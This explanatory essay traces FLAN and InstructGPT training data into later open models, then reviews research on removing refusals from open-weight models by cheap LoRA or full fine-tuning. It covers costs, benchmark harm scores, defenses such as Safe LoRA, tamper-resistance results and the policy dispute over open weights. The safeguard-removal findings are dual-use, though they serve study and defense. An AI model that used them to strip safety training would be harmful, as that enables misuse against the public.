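In the InstructGPT paper of March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the FLAN and T0 data could produce a good assistant. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and had people compare the outputs with InstructGPT's on requests from OpenAI's customers. People preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time, both plus or minus four points. They preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt 71% of the time. On these requests,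 then, instruction tuning on a million examples improved GPT-3 about as much as a good prompt did.

The gap must come mostly from the training examples rather than from RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues also compared both models with a version of GPT-3 that had gone through only the first of InstructGPT's three steps, the training on demonstrations. People preferred the FLAN model's output to this version's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's only 26.8%. All three started from the same base model and had ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so they differed mainly in their examples.

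Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons why the public datasets did badly. First, researchers design them around tasks that a program can grade, mainly classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A typical request was for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Second, public datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those of real users.

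The comparison somewhat favoured InstructGPT, because the test requests came from the same source as most of its training prompts, though from different customers, and because neither FLAN nor T0 was meant for writing stories. But RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French translation, until the researchers mixed some of the original next-token training back in. They thought the most broadly capable model would combine both kinds of data.

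Customers had typed those requests into an early version of InstructGPT, which was trained on demonstrations and came out eight months before FLAN. OpenAI therefore cannot have got the idea of training a model to follow instructions from FLAN or T0. InstructGPT belongs to a parallel line of work that started from human feedback, and it is a closer ancestor of ChatGPT than FLAN or T0.

Longpre and colleagues list several collections of the same kind that came before FLAN and T0. One of them, Natural Instructions, from April 2021, trained a model of only 140 million weights on 61 tasks. FLAN and T0 showed that the approach worked with much larger models and on kinds of task kept out of training.

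### FLAN data in later open models

The evidence for direct descent is in the data. The Flan Collection, a set of 1,836 tasks that Google used for Flan-T5, combined the FLAN and T0 datasets with a third large collection, Super-Natural Instructions, and added dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning. Jason Wei and Albert Webson, lead authors on FLAN and T0 respectively, helped write the paper about the collection.

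Longpre and colleagues measured what each source contributed by leaving it out. A T5 model with 3 billion weights scored 47.3% on MMLU when trained on all the sources, 45.7% without the FLAN data and 44.7% without the rest of the T0 data. Leaving out any other source lowered the score by half a point at most. Removing the examples that swapped a task's input and output, a technique both teams had used in 2021, had a larger effect. In the finished mixture, it lowered the MMLU score from 50.3% to 41.7%.

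The collection also borrowed a training method from OpenAI, so by 2022 the two lines of work were no longer fully separate. Ouyang and colleagues had mixed training prompts with and without solved examples, but had not tested whether this helped. Longpre and colleagues found that it improved performance on both kinds of prompt.

Later open models combined them. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was trained first with supervised instruction tuning, then on preferences, and finally with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues credit InstructGPT and similar models with the early standard recipe. They included FLAN data for diversity and describe it as a compilation of classical language tasks. The table shows how much FLAN data went into three of Ai2's supervised tuning mixtures. The Tülu 2 figures are rounded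 and come from *DynamixSFT* (2025), and the Olmo 3 figures come from Ai2's own report, *Olmo 3* (2025).

| Mixture | Year | FLAN examples | All examples | FLAN share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | 2023 | 100,000 | 320,000 | 31% |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | 89,982 | 939,344 | 9.6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | 89,981 | 2,152,112 | 4.2% |

The amount of FLAN data has hardly changed since 2023, but its share has fallen because developers have added so much other data, notably mathematics, code and real conversations. People outside Ai2 also use these mixtures. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned on a version of the Tülu 3 data, with FLAN among its general sources. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) counts 14,486 FLAN items in Olmo 3's preference data.

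FLAN data is also now used earlier in training. Developers often add a "midtraining" stage between initial training and fine-tuning, using a smaller and better selection of text. FLAN made up about 17% of the tokens in the two smaller midtraining samples for Olmo 2, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), and 5% for Olmo 3. The models Ai2 releases as base models have therefore already trained on instructions.

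Olmo 3's reasoning model uses less of the original data. Its supervised stage has no FLAN examples. Its preference stage takes 19,660 of its 200,000 prompts from FLAN, but without FLAN's answers. A large Qwen model wrote the preferred response to each prompt, and a tiny one wrote the rejected response.

This evidence covers only developers who publish their data. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released the data used after initial training. It is unknown whether ChatGPT or its competitors trained on FLAN or T0 data.

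Ai2 also tested what FLAN data still adds in trials for Olmo 3's supervised stage, starting with a general mixture of 100,000 examples and adding one source at a time. FLAN raised the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 29.5 to 35.0 and on school mathematics from 30.1 to 34.7. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, the score stayed at 5.8. Adding WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised it to 19.2. This agrees with OpenAI's 2022 result: instructions made from research datasets help with questions that have a right answer, but do little for the open-ended requests people often bring to an assistant.

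## Cheap fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, 2023 to 2026

In a short note on ethics in the FLAN paper, Wei and colleagues wrote that instruction-tuned models might need less data and expertise to use, and that these lower barriers could increase both the benefits and the risks. They were referring to using a model as it is, whereas LoRA lowered the cost of changing one, including how it responds to dangerous requests.

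### Why fine-tuning can undo refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals and by RLHF. These methods make refusals more probable but don't erase what the model learned in its initial training. Models get most of their knowledge from that training, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Harmful answers are therefore improbable but still possible, and further fine-tuning can make them more probable again.

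The change also seems to be small. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) cites several studies in which one or a few directions in a model's weights or internal vectors largely controlled whether it refused. A low-rank add-on is well suited to changing a few directions.

The problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2-Chat model with 70 billion weights to about 1% on two tests. They spent under $200 and used one graphics processor.

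### How much of the risk comes from LoRA

Full fine-tuning removes safeguards just as well as LoRA. In the broadest comparison, *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights to nine kinds of tampering. For each model and method, they searched for the most damaging version that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by a tenth or less, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for specific and convincing help. The average was 0.82 after full fine-tuning on harmful data and 0.81 after LoRA.

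Two earlier studies compared the methods on fewer models. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, deliberately trained a small Llama 2-Chat model on harmful data. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, studied LLaVA, a family of models that developers had made by fine-tuning a language model to handle images. LLaVA's training data accidentally included some harmful items, so the researchers removed those they could find and retrained the models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

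| Model and training data | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, harmful data | 3.03 | 95.45 | 95.76 |
| LLaVA 7B, original data | 3.28 | 6.45 | 10.62 |
| LLaVA 7B, cleaned data | 3.28 | 5.77 | 5.96 |
| LLaVA 13B, original data | 0.38 | 2.12 | 4.42 |
| LLaVA 13B, cleaned data | 0.38 | 1.73 | 0.96 |

With the original data, LoRA made LLaVA less safe than full fine-tuning did. With the cleaned data, the difference almost disappeared in the smaller model, and LoRA left the larger model safer than full fine-tuning did. Zong and colleagues suspect that a model trained with LoRA learns more readily from a small number of harmful examples. They may be right, but the differences are only a few percentage points and come from two sizes of one model.

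Even the cleaned data left the models somewhat less safe than before. Qi and colleagues had already found in 2023 that harmless training data weakened the safeguards of language models. They also showed that an attacker doesn't need the weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models on the companies' servers, and Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20, as Gomes (2026) recounts in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

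LoRA therefore mainly lowers the cost. If memory use scales as it did for GPT-3, fully fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights takes about 480 GB, or six large graphics processors. LoRA can do it with one if the frozen weights are compressed. Many more people can do this, though a small company could have rented six processors anyway. LoRA helps less with the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers.

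### LoRA as a safety tool

The same method can protect safeguards. Safe LoRA, the technique that Hsu and colleagues proposed, is for people who want to fine-tune a model and keep its refusals. It needs no extra training. For each weight matrix it takes the difference between the chat model and the base model it came from,

V = W(chat) − W(base)

which roughly records what instruction tuning and safety training changed. From this it computes

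C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where Vᵀ is V with rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Multiplying a LoRA update BA by C emphasizes the part that lies along directions in which the earlier training had changed the model strongly. If CBA points in much the same direction as BA, the update stays as it is. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, CBA replaces BA.

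On a Llama 2-Chat model fine-tuned with LoRA on harmful data, Safe LoRA cut the share of requests not refused from 95.76% to 3.03%, the same as before the fine-tuning. The model's score for general conversation also returned almost exactly to its original value. Safe LoRA altered every layer in this test, so it may simply have undone most of that fine-tuning.

After LoRA training on harmless conversation summaries, the model's summaries overlapped with human ones by about 50%, up from 34%, but it failed to refuse 9.70% of harmful requests. Safe LoRA kept the improvement and lowered the failures to 3.94%. With Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions, Safe LoRA lowered failures from 86.67% to 6.67%. The 86.67% figure overstates the danger, because Hsu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock phrase of refusal as a failure. When GPT-4 rated those answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (most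 harmful), the average was 2.25, compared with 4.66 after training on harmful data.

LoRA can also add safeguards. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), Mou, Zhou and colleagues trained three chat models to give safe responses to 4,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. They used full fine-tuning with these examples alone, full fine-tuning with 12,000 ordinary examples mixed in, and LoRA with the safety examples alone. The results for two of the models, in percent, were:

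| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Knowledge test | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
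| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the models also began to refuse harmless requests, which probably explains why the Llama model scored 9.34% on a multiple-choice test. LoRA made the models slightly less safe than full fine-tuning did, but preserved nearly all their other abilities. This advantage depended on the training method. When Mou and colleagues instead trained Qwen on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, 29.40% of jailbreaks succeeded after LoRA, compared with 15.95% after full fine-tuning on the same safety data.

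Xue and Mirzasoleiman used LoRA to teach three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and safety training often makes them worse at reasoning, a loss that researchers call the "safety tax". In tests on mathematics, science and programming, the models trained with LoRA reasoned almost as well as before, and they were about as safe as models trained with full fine-tuning. Rank 1 was enough to achieve this in the 14-billion-weight model.

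They explain this with a simplified linear model in which refusing and reasoning depend on separate directions in the input. If refusing takes a change of rank s and LoRA has a rank r of at least s, then, apart from a small remainder,

damage to the old ability ≤ K(r − s)/d

where K is the error of a model that has lost the ability completely and d is roughly the number of directions over which the ability is spread. Reasoning is presumably spread over many directions, so a rank that is slightly too high does little harm. A simpler ability should suffer more. When they gave the same safety training to a 1.5-billion-weight model that follows instructions but does not reason at length, LoRA indeed lost its advantage. But the models that Mou and colleagues trained successfully were not reasoning models either, so the small model's size or the choice of tests may matter as much as the kind of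 ability.

LoRA also works for training filters, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a classifier of unsafe prompts averaged 84.45% accuracy with LoRA and 84.07% with full fine-tuning, over 15 runs each. A first comparison had been inconclusive until LoRA was given a better learning rate. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the filter, just as they can leave out Safe LoRA, so protection against a deliberate attacker has to be in the weights and survive changes to them.

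### Tamper resistance in 2026

No tested defense reliably prevents fine-tuning from removing safeguards. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five versions of a Llama 3 model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. In all 21, the most effective attack reached a harm score above 0.74. TAR, the best of the five defenses, lowered the highest harm score by 0.12. It also lowered the model's score on the general knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack, partly because the model stopped following the required answer format.

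They then applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models, with similar results. Some defenses helped against a deliberately weakened attack once the researchers had tuned them. One, Booster, cut the harm score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. But a full-strength LoRA attack still reached a harm score of at least 0.82 against every version of the two defenses they had tuned. Such defenses might limit accidental damage, or help a company that restricts what its customers can train on. Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests, where LoRA raised the harm score to 0.86 for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and 0.93 for a 70-billion-weight Llama model.

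Developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues estimate that even the best defenses withstand only several hundred when other researchers test them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this estimate. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the initial training data, so that an attacker has little knowledge to bring out. Casper and colleagues judge that removing whole areas of science can give more durable protection, while filtering for simpler traits such as toxicity does not. However, a model that lacks the knowledge can still use a textbook or paper included in the prompt.

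In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues cast doubt on whether this protection can be certified, meaning guaranteed to withstand at least a certain number of an attacker's training steps. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they proved that the absence of information in the released model cannot provide such a guarantee by itself. For example, a network whose last layer consists of zeros gives the same output for every input and so reveals nothing about any subject, but its earlier layers may still compute everything needed. They constructed a case of this kind in which one training step restores the ability.

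The researchers also used the fact that different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function but some train faster than others, so an attacker can choose a fast one. They tested this on two existing models of 6.9 billion weights, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. They fine-tuned both on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. After the same number of steps, the filtered model got 58.5% of the training questions right and the unfiltered one 68.9%. When the researchers first rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, it reached 69.3%.

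Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. Their results are less clear on questions left out of the fine-tuning, where the rewriting raised the filtered model from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The remaining gap is uncertain because there were only three runs of each. An attacker could also look for a faster version of the unfiltered model. Filtering may therefore still slow an attack somewhat, but a delay measured on the weights as released is not guaranteed to hold.

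A developer can't guarantee that a model's safeguards will hold, but can try to remove them before release and test what the model can then do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test. Their paper first circulated in 2025, so it may miss more recent releases.

### The dispute over open weights

The case for restricting open weights is that a release cannot be undone. A company can correct or withdraw a closed model and watch for misuse, but it can do none of this once the weights are public. One person who removes the safeguards can then share the altered model with everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have deliberately disabled the safeguards of thousands of open-weight text models, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual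 abuse material. Open models also trail the best closed ones by only months, so dangerous abilities in closed models may soon appear in open ones.

Open weights also have considerable benefits. They let outside researchers examine a model, let hospitals and companies keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let people adapt models to languages that large developers neglect. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), for the judgment that such benefits may outweigh the additional risk of releasing weights. Bengio and colleagues define this marginal risk as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, another model of ordinary ability adds little risk, and the hard cases are the most capable releases. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organization Concordia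 AI and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, accept that developers should set stricter limits for open releases because they cannot add controls later.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction misses the real problem, since fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards of closed models when a company offers it as a service. Gomes adds that restriction would make countries without large data centres more dependent on foreign companies and push some users towards unsupervised suppliers. The point about closed models is correct but weaker than Gomes suggests, because a company that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and close the customer's account. These checks can fail, but nobody can make them when the weights are open.

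Gomes would rather control the hardware, for example with chips that keep verifiable records of training runs and limits on unrecorded runs. This could work for large training runs, but a job that needs only one processor is much harder to detect, especially since the chips already in use lack such controls.

The EU's AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models, has a similar difficulty with small fine-tuning jobs. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The indicative threshold is more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Gomes argues that removing safeguards falls far below any such threshold, and a rough calculation supports this. Under the guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³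 operations. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²², which would take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second just over a year. With $200, one can rent such a chip for a few days. The gap is wider for models that took more computing to train.

The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission might still treat a change that used little compute as significant because of its effects. Other laws also apply. Gomes points to criminal law and to the EU's revised product liability rules, which can make companies responsible for the modified models they deploy. But someone who removes a model's safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to file the documents required of a provider. Regulators can more easily reach the original developer, and could require it to run the kind of test that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss before releasing a model's weights.
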